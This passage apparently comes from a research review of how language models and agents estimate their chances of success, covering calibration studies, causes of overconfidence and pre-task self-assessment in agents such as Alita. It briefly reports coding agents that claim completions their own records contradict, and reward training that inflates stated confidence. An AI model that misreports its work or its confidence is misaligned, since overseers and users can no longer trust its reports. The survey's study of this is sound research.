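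The Sonnet models' AUROC rose over the first few steps, then fell below where it had started. Their confidence climbed quickly on tasks they would solve and slowly on tasks they would fail, so the gap widened at first, but confidence on the failing tasks later caught up. Their estimates were therefore most informative a few steps in, after they had looked around but before they had become confident in a solution. Asking them to reflect on the submitted work recovered some of the lost AUROC for several of them.

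Both studies found that, late in a task, Claude models became worse at telling successes from failures, but Sonnet's confidence rose while Opus 4.5's fell sharply. The studies used different models and benchmarks, and they also gave the estimator different roles. Barkan and colleagues' agents judged their own work in progress, while Kaddour and colleagues' agents read a record of another agent's work and were given a prompt that mentioned confusion. Since chat models are more confident in answers presented as their own, the difference in roles could explain part of the conflict. Running both set-ups on the same model and tasks would settle the question, but nobody has done this yet.

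### When the last step is informative

Newer evidence from other kinds of work is more encouraging about estimates at the end of a task. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models (models that anyone can download) as research agents. The agents answered expert-level questions, or questions that take a long web search, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step.

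Halfway through, the average AUROC was no higher than 0.60, and 90% of the way through it was still below 0.70. It rose to 0.85 at the final step. The researchers also tried measures based on the probabilities the models assigned to their words, but none predicted failure better than stated confidence did. The agents were overconfident throughout. Their average confidence was 77% halfway through and still 65% at the end, while their true success rate was 31%.

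Li and colleagues attribute the weak early estimates to "path switching". On BrowseComp, an English-language search benchmark, 87% of runs contained at least one explicit change of direction, such as "let me try a different approach", and the average run had more than eight. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, then rose to 85% when it combined the clues and found the right man. The early estimates were for searches that the agent was about to abandon, and confidence began to track the outcome only after the last switch.

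If that is right, early estimates should be better in tasks where changing course is harder. In coding, a command can create or alter files, so early mistakes tend to persist. On TerminalBench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, three of the models had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78 at the halfway point, and they switched approach less often. These AUROCs are higher than any Kaddour and colleagues found mid-task, though Gemini's 0.64 comes close.

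The final estimates are even further apart. Li and colleagues' agents reached 0.79 to 0.87 at the end of the command-line tasks, while Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers reached 0.51 to 0.58 on finished patches. One likely reason is that the command-line agents had run their own code and seen the output, but the reviewers could only read the patches.

 Even so, access to the record is no guarantee that an agent will use it. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, found that they "claim completions their own records contradict". (Training can improve the early estimates, as Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, found, but the agents described here had no such training.)

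For search tasks, Li and colleagues recommend waiting until the agent finishes and restarting it if its final confidence is low. In their tests, this produced more correct answers than interrupting the agent whenever its confidence dipped, and took a similar number of steps.

### Debates in which both sides expect to win

All of these studies rely on an answer key, such as a set of software tests, and a flaw in the key could make a model look overconfident when it isn't. A debate avoids this problem because exactly one side wins, so the average debater's chance of winning is 50% whoever the judge is.

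In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) staged 60 policy debates among ten models. Each debate had three rounds, and each model privately stated its chance of winning after every speech it gave. The average was 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the closing ones. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended up giving themselves at least a 75% chance.

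The paper's description of this last result as a logical impossibility is a little too strong. Each model had access to its own latest speech but not its opponent's, so both sides could occasionally have good reason to give high estimates. But this can't explain why closing estimates were, on average, 33 points too high across all the debates.

The researchers also had the models debate copies of themselves, after telling them that their opponent was equally capable. Their average confidence still rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the researchers told them outright that they had a 50% chance of winning, their average confidence started at 50.0% and rose to 57.1%. Asking them to think through how the opponent might win limited the rise to about three points, which was better than most variations.

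Expecting to beat an opponent is overplacement, in Moore and Healy's terms, so the size of the error doesn't carry over to an agent judging whether it can fix a bug. The useful finding for agents is that the models became more confident as the debate went on, even though each round brought new counter-arguments. The researchers couldn't check whether confidence tracked the quality of the arguments, because their AI judges disagreed with one another and sometimes gave different verdicts on the same debate.

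### Learning from contracts that lose money

Feedback should be easier to use when it is explicit. In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine contracts, each for one short Python task. Before accepting or declining each contract, the model stated its chance of success. Correct code earned a dollar, incorrect code lost a dollar, and declining cost nothing. The earlier contracts, code and results stayed in the conversation, and the instructions described a failed contract as a sign of overconfidence.

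Half of the contracts were solvable and came from the tasks that every model had solved in the first experiment, while the rest came from the tasks that none had solved. Each model went through all 512 (2⁹) possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable tasks, with hidden reasoning switched off.

If a model accepts a share *a* of the solvable contracts and a share *b* of the unsolvable ones, its expected profit per contract is

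0.5*a* − 0.5*b* dollars

Accepting everything earns nothing on average, and so does declining at random, because *a* and *b* are then equal. Perfect judgement earns 50 cents.

The models responded differently to the same experience. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before, and its profit stayed around zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut back, and by the fifth contract it was accepting about half, which is the ideal rate. Its profits rose, as did those of the other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5. Generally more capable models didn't always do better, as Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnets.

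The successful models had not become much better at judging tasks. Sonnet 3.5's AUROC did not improve at all, and the others' rose only slightly. Suppose a model at first accepts 98% of solvable contracts and 90% of unsolvable ones, for a profit of 4 cents per contract. It then demands a higher estimate before accepting, and takes 66% and 34%, for a profit of 16 cents. Its estimates can rank the tasks in exactly the same order both times. The model earns more because it has moved its cut-off to a place where the ranking is useful. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

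Such a gain depends on the model already having some ability to tell tasks it can solve from tasks it can't. The contracts may have made that easier than it is in real work, because they left out every task that some models could solve and others couldn't, and real work includes many of these.

The models' stated estimates changed less than their decisions. After eight contracts, about half of them impossible, every model still predicted success on more than half of the tasks. A model could therefore decline a contract even though it gave itself better than even odds of success. This makes sense if the model weights losses more heavily than equal gains, but seems irrational if its only goal is to maximize average profit.

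To test this, the researchers looked for a cut-off in each model's decisions, allowing it to vary with the money the model had made so far. The models kept to their cut-offs quite consistently. At the cut-off *p*, a model with *w* dollars should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so that

*p* · *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*)

where *u* is the value it places on having a given sum. Setting *u*(0) = 0 and *u*(1) = 1 fixes the scale, and the other values follow one at a time. For example, a model with no money and a cut-off of 75% must have *u*(−1) = −3, which means that it treats losing a dollar as three times as bad as winning one is good. All the models turned out to be averse to risk, and all valued more money above less. Their choices were roughly rational given their estimates, and the inflated estimates were what cost them money.

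This result is somewhat weaker than it seems, because a model that accepts nearly everything fits a very low cut-off almost automatically. The models also wrote the estimate and the decision in the same reply, which makes the two more likely to match. Still, the result suggests that a self-assessment prompt may work better if it states the consequences of failure and asks for a decision, since some models adjusted their decisions far more than their percentage estimates.

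### When the feedback is unreliable

An agent in ordinary use is rarely told clearly whether it did a task correctly. Users accept wrong answers, question right ones and often say nothing useful. *LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied how well models can judge themselves from this kind of feedback.

Eighteen models answered multiple-choice questions from 20 school and university subjects, in sessions of 50 questions. After each answer, a simulated user reacted. In three of the subjects, the user was an expert and was supposed to confirm right answers and correct wrong ones. In the others, the user accepted right answers and either accepted wrong ones or sounded unsure. At the end of a session, the model read a shortened record of the questions and reactions and estimated its accuracy in each subject.

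The main score is one minus the average error of these estimates. Without any record, the models scored 0.747 on average, so they were off by about 25 percentage points per subject. After reading the record, they scored 0.674, an error of about 33 points. Fifteen of the 18 models scored lower with the record. Answering 50% for every subject would have scored about 0.62.

The models' prior impressions predicted their accuracy better than the record did, even though the comparison should have favoured the record. Each session had only two or three questions per subject, so the accuracy to be estimated depended heavily on luck, and only the record contained any trace of that luck.

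The errors in the estimates came mostly from the feedback. When Yin and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro a correct label for every answer, the estimates were off by about one point or less. The small model Qwen2.5-7B was still off by 16 points, so it also had trouble adding up the results. With 30% of the labels flipped, GPT-5.5's error rose to 28 points. Simply counting the labels would give a similar error. If a model gets 93% of its answers right and 30% of the labels are wrong, about 67% of the answers will be labeled correct, which is 26 points too low. GPT-5.5 seems to have mostly accepted the labels as given.

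All 18 models could repeat their accuracy figures exactly when the prompt supplied them. For an agent builder, the simplest remedy may be to record successes and failures outside the model, using checks that don't depend on the user's mood, and put the totals in the prompt.

Unlike the coding agents, several of the newer models underestimated themselves. Without a record, Claude Opus 4.7 underestimated its accuracy by 22 points on average, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 68, although both got more than 90% of the questions right. On MMLU-Pro, a harder set of questions, DeepSeek's average estimate matched its score of 86%, while GPT-5.4 predicted 84% and got 60%. A correction that fits a model on one set of questions can therefore be badly wrong on another.

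Even an accurate record may not predict performance on the next job well. In a separate test, six small Qwen models with access to tools answered eight questions per subject, and the researchers used results from the first four to predict the last four. For three of the six models, the overall average predicted better than the model's record in the subject. Four questions are too few to reveal a real strength or weakness, and an agent that has tried a kind of job only once or twice has even less evidence.

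## Why models overestimate what they can do

Models' estimates of what they can do are usually too high and are poor predictors of which tasks they will complete. One possible explanation is that training rewards confidence. Models may also lack a record of their own results, or judge tasks by how familiar they look. They may even have information about their limits that their stated estimates don't reflect. More than one of these explanations could be true. Much of the evidence comes from small or older models, and some of it concerns confidence in a finished answer rather than estimates made before starting a task.

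### Rewards for confident attempts

On most tests of language models, a right answer earns a point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that a model graded this way scores best by always answering. An answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, which beats zero however unsure the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked gave no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, the original version of the coding tests in the previous section.

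The incentive changes if errors cost points. Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90%, for example, an error costs nine points, so a model that is 80% sure should decline.

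This argument explains why a model attempts tasks it will probably fail, but not why it overstates its chances. A student who guesses on every exam question can still admit that half the answers were guesses. The main scores on those nine benchmarks don't depend on any probability the model states, so inflating one doesn't change the score. Kalai and colleagues also reprint OpenAI's charts of the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to the answer letters on multiple-choice questions. Those probabilities matched the model's accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards, but they aren't estimates the model stated.

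Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) found in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers often use to train chat models, can directly raise the confidence those models state. In RLHF, a reward model learns to score replies from people's choices between pairs of them, and training then pushes the chat model towards replies that score highly. Leng and colleagues took two copies of the same reply and added a confidence score of 7 to 10 to one and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently preferred the more confident copy, whether the reply was good or bad. Chat models also stated higher confidence after RLHF than before it.

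To test whether the reward model's preference was a cause, the researchers retrained it to favour high confidence on good replies and low confidence on poor ones. Chat models trained with the new version were better calibrated than models trained on the same prompts with the ordinary reward model. On GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, one model's calibration error was 6.4 points lower than with standard training, and its accuracy was 2.7 points higher.

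This is good evidence that reward training can inflate stated confidence, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the confidence changed with it. But they tested only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which stated their confidence after answering. Reward training also can't affect every model the same way, since Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which presumably went through similar training, underestimated themselves on the school and university questions in Yin and colleagues' tests.

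### No record of past results

Unlike a programmer who remembers roughly how their last fifty bug fixes went, a model has no memory of its past results unless someone puts them into its training data or its prompt. Most of its training text describes other people and older systems, so its estimates of its own abilities may reflect what those people and systems could do, or just how people usually talk about confidence.

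Earlier findings described in the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) suggest that models' stated confidence imitates the way people talk in the training text. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) looks for the text responsible. For each question, it finds ten training examples that resemble the question and answer and ten that resemble the statement of confidence, then estimates which set influenced the stated confidence more. Larger models were no more likely than smaller ones to draw mainly on the examples that resemble the question and answer. Because these are only estimates of influence, removing the confident phrases and retraining the model would be a stronger test.

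*Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models have special knowledge of their own performance. If they do, a model should predict its own results better than another model can. The researchers trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from an exam question alone, whether each model would answer it correctly. Qwen predicted Llama's results about as well as Llama did (78.2% of predictions were right, against 77.6%), and the two also predicted Qwen's results about equally well.

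However, Llama answered about 78.3% of the questions correctly, so predicting success every time would have scored just as well. The tie may mean only that neither model learned much from the question. Self-prediction also had no advantage when the researchers showed the models the answers or used models without special training.

Supplying a record of past results did help. The researchers trained one small model on the results of eight models, and it predicted each model's results better than a predictor trained on that model alone, with an average AUROC gain of 0.041. In another test, they showed Qwen3-32B five similar past questions with the answers and results. Its AUROC for judging Gemma3-27B's answers rose from 0.73 to 0.80, but the same method didn't help a smaller model.

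These experiments show that a record can improve predictions, but they don't show that lacking one makes agents overconfident. The predictors in both tests could see the answers, and in the second test one model judged another. A direct test would give otherwise identical models different amounts of training on their own results, then compare the estimates they make before attempting a task. No one seems to have published such a test.

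A model that simply doesn't know its own record should guess too low about as often as too high. Since the errors are mostly overestimates, something else must also push the guesses upward, such as optimistic training text or rewards for confidence.

### Judging a task by how it looks

A model may also judge a task by how familiar or plausible it looks. A request to sort a table with a well-known Python library looks routine, even if one odd requirement makes the model fail nine times in ten. Since models are trained on text about nearly everything, most tasks would look familiar and most estimates would be high. This would also fit the single-step tests, where estimates changed little with difficulty.

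*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) used a "Delegate Game" to study the cues behind models' confidence. Each model first took a test of factual or scientific questions. In the game, it saw each question again and chose whether to answer it or pass it to a teammate, whose earlier results were in the prompt. The aim was to maximize the pair's total of right answers. The game measures confidence through the model's decisions, without asking the model to state it.

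Ackerman then checked what predicted whether a model chose to answer a question. After he controlled for visible features such as topic and question length, the correlation between this choice and the model's earlier success on the question was at most 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. The visible features, combined with the model's guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer, often predicted the choice at least as well as earlier success did.

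Nearly 30% of the features that predicted delegation were misleading cues because they were associated with higher accuracy, so the models were delegating questions they were relatively good at. For example, several models delegated more often when a factual question asked for a number, although they had done better than average on those questions.

The interim report on the game, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, found that models tended to be overconfident on reasoning questions. It suggests that the unfamiliar names that factual questions often contain may act as a warning. A hard reasoning problem may lack this warning because it can consist entirely of familiar words.

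Other results seem to contradict Ackerman's. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o multiple-choice trivia questions, first without an option to abstain and then with one. The probability GPT-4o assigned to its chosen answer the first time predicted whether it would abstain the second time. This effect was about ten times as large as the effect of the question's difficulty, its wording and topic, or how well it matched retrieved reference material.

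But familiarity may have produced the confidence, in which case controlling for confidence would hide familiarity's effect. The study also left out the cue that Ackerman added, the model's guess at how hard a question is for people. Both studies measured cues without changing them. A better test would be to make a task look more familiar without making it easier, and see whether the model's estimate rises.

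### Information that doesn't reach the stated estimate

The remaining explanation is that a model has usable information about its chances of success but doesn't report it. The main evidence comes from probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) built probes for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

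1. Give the model a trivia question and record its activations at the end of the question, before it produces any of the answer.
2. Let the model answer, and mark the answer right or wrong.
3. Average the activations over all the questions it got right, and separately over all those it got wrong.
4. Score a new question by how far its activations lie along the line from the "wrong" average to the "right" one.

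If **h** is the new question's activations, **r** and **w** are the two averages and **m** is the point midway between them, the score is

score = (**h** − **m**) · (**r** − **w**) / |**r** − **w**|

A positive score means the question falls on the same side as those the model answered correctly. The scores rank questions but aren't probabilities, so the researchers evaluated them with AUROC.

They compared the probe with the model's stated confidence and with a classifier that used only the text of the question. The table below gives the AUROCs for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B. The probe and the text classifier were trained only on trivia, so the other rows show whether they work on new material.

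| Questions | Text classifier | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| General trivia | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Countries that cities are in | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.45 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

On the four kinds of factual question, the probe was much better than the model's own statements at telling successes from failures. The other models showed a similar pattern on trivia, where their probes scored 0.73 to 0.80 and their stated confidence scored 0.50 to 0.64. However, the text classifier beat the probe on trivia for five of the six models, which means much of the information is in the question itself. The probe did better than the classifier when the subject changed.

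The probe failed on maths word problems for every model, with AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.60, possibly because success depends on reasoning steps that haven't happened yet. An agent's work is usually more like a long maths problem than a question about a city, so before an agent starts a task, a similar probe may find little information about whether it will succeed.

Like P(IK), a probe may only detect that a question is hard in general. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this by predicting one model's success from another model's activations. On the full sets of questions, the other model's activations usually predicted success about as well as the model's own. But the models had the same result, right or wrong, on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions, so a probe that predicted one model's success would mostly predict the other's too.

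The researchers therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions, but still none on maths questions. This fits Kadavath and colleagues' earlier finding that models have a small amount of self-knowledge about trivia.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found a similar limit early in reasoning. Once the analysis accounted for question difficulty, the model's activations added little to predictions of correctness across questions. They could still help distinguish correct from incorrect attempts at the same question, which difficulty alone can't do.

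None of this rules out the explanation. If a model's activations show that a question is hard for everyone, but the model still outputs 95% confidence in its answer, that figure leaves out useful information.

Miao and Ungar (2026) make the strongest case for this kind of failure in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. They trained one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it would state when told not to answer. The two probes used almost perpendicular directions in the model's activations. They then steered Llama-3.1-8B by adding a confidence direction to its activations, which moved its average stated confidence on one set of maths problems from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%, depending on the direction and strength of the steering.

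The steering shows that this direction affects what the model states, but the evidence that the model has an accurate estimate it fails to use comes from the probes. The right angle between the probes is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because perpendicular probes can still give similar readings if the activations they rely on rise and fall together.

### Do models act on their own confidence?

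If a model's internal confidence affects what it does, a prompt might be able to draw on that confidence. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether it affects behaviour by steering Gemma 3 27B towards low or high confidence while it chose between answering and abstaining. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when steered towards low confidence and on 7.0% when steered towards high confidence.

The effect is causal, but it is unclear what the researchers changed. They built the steering direction by comparing cases where the model strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining with cases where the preference was slight. The direction may therefore represent willingness to answer as well as confidence in being right. When steering raised the share of questions the model answered from 33.5% to 93%, its accuracy on those it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, so it had not been very good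 at abstaining on questions it would get wrong. A probe of Gemma's activations just before it answered also separated right answers from wrong ones only weakly (AUROC 0.59), so on these questions the model had little hidden information to report about whether its answers were right.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) suggests that a model's stated confidence may reflect how ready it is to stand by an answer more than whether the answer is right. Models answered questions, rated their confidence, and later decided whether to show the answer to a user or say "I don't know". In most tests, the ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted correctness. Kumaran then removed the part of each rating that overlapped with the probabilities the model had assigned to the options. The remainder still predicted the decision but barely predicted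 correctness. These results matter for interpreting estimates made after an attempt, but the study didn't test estimates made before one.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook-style overview, concludes that the wider evidence on whether models can report their internal states is mixed. In one experiment it cites, a model trained to predict its own behaviour seemed to draw on information that its past behaviour didn't reveal. In another, models' judgements about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

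*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that several results that seem to show introspection have simpler explanations. In one kind of experiment, models learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. The paper found that a simple classifier could do as well using only the input text. In another, models had to notice when researchers tampered with their activations, but open models often reported tampering when only the prompt was unusual. Neither experiment tested whether models can predict their own success, but the same problem applies there. A correct prediction such as "I will probably fail this" is not evidence of self-knowledge if anyone could make it from the question alone.

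### What each explanation predicts about asking

The explanations lead to different predictions about how a model will respond when asked whether it can do a task. If rewards for confidence cause the overconfidence, stating a penalty for errors might make the model more cautious, but a lasting correction would require training. In Barkan and colleagues' coding test, every model overestimated itself despite such a warning.

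If models overestimate their abilities because they have no record of their results, better questions shouldn't help, since no wording can elicit results a model never had. Adding those results to the prompt should help, and GPT-5.5's estimates were almost exact when Yin and colleagues gave it correct labels for its answers.

If models judge a task by how familiar it looks, rewording the task should change their estimate of whether they can do it, even when the task stays the same. Asking a model for the specific steps and tools it would need might help when doing so reveals a hidden difficulty. Otherwise, the model would still be judging the task by how familiar the request looks.

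Better questions help most if the model holds information that it doesn't report. Miao and Ungar's results suggest asking for confidence separately from the answer. The directions for confidence and accuracy were weakly aligned when the two were requested separately, but opposed when the model solved the problem and rated itself in the same reply. Any benefit should be larger on factual questions than on long tasks, since the probes found little advance information about multi-step problems. It should also include a higher AUROC, not only lower estimates.

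## How a pre-task self-assessment prompt looks for missing abilities

Alita is a general-purpose agent that Jiahao Qiu and colleagues released in May 2025. Before Alita starts a task, its model assesses whether the system's abilities and tools are enough. If they aren't, the model outlines the tools it would need, and Alita tries to build them. Later systems look for gaps in other ways, such as checking a task's requirements against a list of tools or studying runs that went badly. Building missing tools clearly helps on some tasks, but Alita's published results don't show how much the self-assessment adds.

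### From a task to a new tool

Most general-purpose agents at the time came with many hand-made tools. Qiu and colleagues argued that developers can't foresee every tool an agent will need, so they gave their agent, Alita, just a text-only web browser, tools for searching the web and the code-sharing site GitHub, and components for writing and running code. An agent that starts with so little needs a way to notice what is missing.

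1. A manager agent receives the task and calls a component named "MCP Brainstorming".
2. This component gives a model the task and a description of the current system. The model judges whether the system can complete the task and, if not, outlines the missing tools.
3. The manager splits the task into parts, and a web agent looks for open-source code and documentation that could help with the new tools.
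4. Another component writes a script for each tool, along with scripts that install the software it depends on and clean up afterwards.
5. Alita runs the script in an isolated environment and revises it if there are errors. If the software won't install, Alita tries other versions or a smaller set of packages, and discards the tool if that fails too.
6. If the script produces the expected result, Alita saves the tool for later tasks.

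MCP (Model Context Protocol) is Anthropic's standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. Alita saves its tools in this format so that other agents can use them.

In one example, Alita needs the subtitles of a YouTube video but has no tool for extracting them. It identifies the gap, searches for a solution and finds the open-source library youtube-transcript-api. It then writes a script that uses the library, sets up a separate software environment for it, and saves the result as a reusable tool. But this gap is easy to spot, and an agent without a brainstorming step might also have noticed it after opening the video's page and finding no transcript.

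Qiu and colleagues say they included the brainstorming step because models are overconfident. They cite Sun and colleagues, who tested only estimates that models made after answering. The reason still holds for most models, because later tests also found overconfidence in estimates made before answering.

If the model reports a gap in step 2 that isn't there, Alita wastes time on an unnecessary tool, but it tests the tool before keeping it. If the model misses a real gap, Alita has no tool to search for or test, and the gap can be discovered only if something goes wrong during the task. An overconfident model is more likely to miss gaps than to imagine them, so the later steps mostly guard against the less likely mistake.

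### Asking about the whole task or checking its parts

The simplest way to look for a gap is to ask the model whether it can do the task. In one prompt from *Beyond Confidence* (2026), a study of self-ratings, the model rates its ability to solve a task from 1 to 10, then either solves it or replies "ABSTAIN". A low rating can prevent a hopeless attempt, but it doesn't show what the model would need. Alita's question is more useful because the model must also outline the missing tools. However, the model answers before the manager has split the task into parts, so it can easily overlook something needed only several steps in.

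Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mem2Evolve*, reverse this order. Their agent plans the task first. A prompt titled "Assess Tool Need" then gives the model the plan and a list of the available tools, and has it break the plan into small required capabilities. The model checks each one in turn:

1. Can the model do this itself, without code?
2. If not, can an existing tool do it?
3. If neither can, record a gap and specify a tool to fill it, with a reason and an example of its input and output.

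For the video job, the plan might require finding the video, getting its transcript and picking out three facts. The agent's search tool can find the video and the model can pick out the facts, so the missing ability is getting the transcript. The model can identify this without judging whether it is good at videos in general.

The paper's formal description of how the agent finds tools uses a simpler rule. It compares the description of a subtask *s* with the descriptions of stored tools, and reuses a tool *m* if the two are similar enough:

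if sim(*s*, *m*) ≥ δ, reuse *m*; otherwise, create a new tool

Here δ is a fixed threshold. This rule involves no self-assessment, but a tool with a similar description can still fail, as a transcript fetcher does on a video without captions.

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SciToolAgent-Evo*, apply a similar check to scientific software, where an agent may need to chain ten tools together. The model writes a short request for each tool the task requires, and the system searches for matches among the tools it already knows. A separate rule then decides whether to use a known tool or try an unfamiliar one. The rule relies on four numbers: how well the best known tool fits, how far ahead it is of the runner-up, how well its scientific purpose matches the request, and how often trying unfamiliar tools has worked before. If **x** is the list of these numbers, the rule chooses the action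 *a* with the higher score:

score(*a*) = **θ**ₐ · **x** + α √(**x**ᵀ **A**ₐ⁻¹ **x**)

The first term predicts how well the action will work, using weights **θ**ₐ that the system learns from past successes and failures. The second term is larger when the system has little experience of similar cases, as recorded in the matrix **A**ₐ, so it encourages the agent to try actions it knows little about. The number α sets the strength of this encouragement. The model describes what the task needs, but the system uses past results to decide whether to look beyond the known tools.

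*BioAgent* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares laboratory protocols with a library of skills that a two-armed robot has already performed successfully in tests. The system turns a written protocol into an ordered list of operations, each with its objects and required outcome, and people check the list. The system then matches the operations to skills in the library. If an operation has no match, the system breaks it down further to see whether the robot can combine existing skills or needs a new one. When the robot had to wash plates, for example, it had no skill for tilting them, so the system requested teaching for that movement and reused existing skills for picking up the plate and removing liquid.

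On its second protocol, the robot reused 17 kinds of skill unchanged, revised two and learned five. Every operation then had a matching skill, but when the researchers switched off error recovery, the robot completed the whole protocol in only 20 of 50 runs. The protocol has 31 operations, and if each had an independent 97% chance of success, the whole sequence would succeed only about 39% of the time (0.97³¹). An inventory check can therefore find no missing skills even when the robot will probably fail the task. With error recovery switched on, the number of successful runs rose to 29.

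### Finding gaps in runs that went badly

An agent can also find missing abilities by attempting the work and looking at where it struggled, instead of predicting what it will lack. *ReSight* (Che, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots that use stored images to answer questions about places they have already visited. One agent answers the questions with a limited number of tool calls. A separate coding agent, with a larger budget, writes programs to solve the same questions and studies the first agent's failed or inefficient runs. It then turns the useful parts of its solutions into tools for the first agent.

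In one task, the robot had to count the phone booths that matched a photo. Searching by text description failed, so the coding agent developed a search by photo and confirmed there were two booths. When the first agent tried the new method, it got confused because the robot had passed the same booths more than once. The coding agent therefore added a step that merges sightings by position and time. A model asked in advance what it lacked might have suggested searching by photo, but would have been much less likely to foresee the double counting.

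This method can also find tools that exist but are too slow. The answering agent can open any stored image, so it might pass an inventory check for finding a particular room sign. But opening the images one at a time could use up all its tool calls. Che and colleagues count this as a capability gap, and the remedy is a tool that reads and indexes the text in all the images beforehand.

With the same answering model and the same limit on its decisions, the new tools raised success on FindingDory, a simulated household test, from 38.3% to 63.8%. On episodes that the coding agent had not explored, success still rose by 28.3 percentage points. In OC-NaVQA, which uses recordings from a real campus, the average error in locating objects fell from 33.1 metres to 24.7. The improvement depended on a second agent that used a different model and much more computing time, so the results don't show what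 the answering model could have discovered by assessing itself.

*Phronix* (2026) also learns from complete runs, and contrasts this with Alita's approach. It turns steps that always work the same way into tools, and keeps steps that require judgement as written skills. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) includes in its definition of a self-evolving agent that the agent must change in a lasting way because of its own runs or feedback. Alita's saved tools arguably meet this condition, but its opening self-assessment alone does not, because the model can make that judgement without any experience of the task.

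A system can learn from a failure only after it happens. That may be acceptable for a wrong answer about phone booths but not for a deleted database. The system also has to recognise its failures. ReSight works without an answer key, so the coding agent must judge whether its own solutions are right, though it can check them against the stored images.

### The argument for asking first

Qiu and colleagues justify their self-assessment prompt in a single sentence about overconfidence. Spelled out in full, the argument needs four premises.

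1. Models overestimate their abilities by default.
2. An explicit question makes a model consider its limits.
3. The model's answer is more accurate than the assumption it would otherwise act on.
4. Acting on the answer improves results.

The first premise is the best supported. Every model that Barkan and colleagues tested was overconfident, although several newer models have underestimated themselves on exam questions. A model that underestimates itself might respond to a prompt like Alita's by building tools it doesn't need.

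The second premise has some support. In Kaddour and colleagues' dark-mode example, the estimating agent named the option it couldn't look up. But a question doesn't always have this effect. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when models had to choose between solving a query and delegating it, they chose to solve more queries than they could, and some chose to solve nearly all of them.

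Testing the third premise requires a comparison with what the agent would do if nobody asked. Usually it would just start work, as if it had everything it needed. Suppose a share *g* of tasks have a gap, the prompt catches a share *h* of those gaps, and it raises a false alarm on a share *f* of the other tasks. Without the prompt, the agent's assumption is wrong on a share *g* of tasks. With it, the share is

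*g*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *g*)*f*

so the prompt improves accuracy only if *gh* > (1 − *g*)*f*. If 20% of tasks have a gap and the prompt catches half of them, it must raise false alarms on fewer than one in eight of the other tasks. If 50% of tasks have a gap, it can raise false alarms on almost half of the others and still be an improvement. Self-assessment is therefore easier to justify for a system like Alita, which starts with hardly any tools, than for an agent that already has most of what it needs.

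The fourth premise also depends on costs. If catching a gap is worth *B* on average and a false alarm costs *C*, the prompt pays off when

*ghB* > (1 − *g*)*fC*

When a failed task is far worse than an unnecessary tool, this can be true even if the third premise is false. The prompt would make the agent's judgement less accurate overall but still prevent the more serious mistakes.

However, *B* may be smaller than it seems, because the agent must still fill a gap after finding it. When Cheng and colleagues' agent built tools for GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, only 32.7% of the tools passed the system's checks on the first attempt. Guidance from earlier tool-building raised this to 51.0%. The agent could repair the tools that failed, but each repair takes time, and a tool that passes the agent's own tests may still give wrong results.

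### How the wording tips the answer

A prompt's wording affects how readily a model reports a gap. Cheng and colleagues' prompt instructs the model to rely on its own abilities first and existing tools second, and to create new tools only "as a last resort". This should reduce false alarms and keep the agent from building several similar tools for the same job. But it probably also makes the model miss more real gaps, and it reinforces an overconfident model's tendency to assume its abilities are enough.

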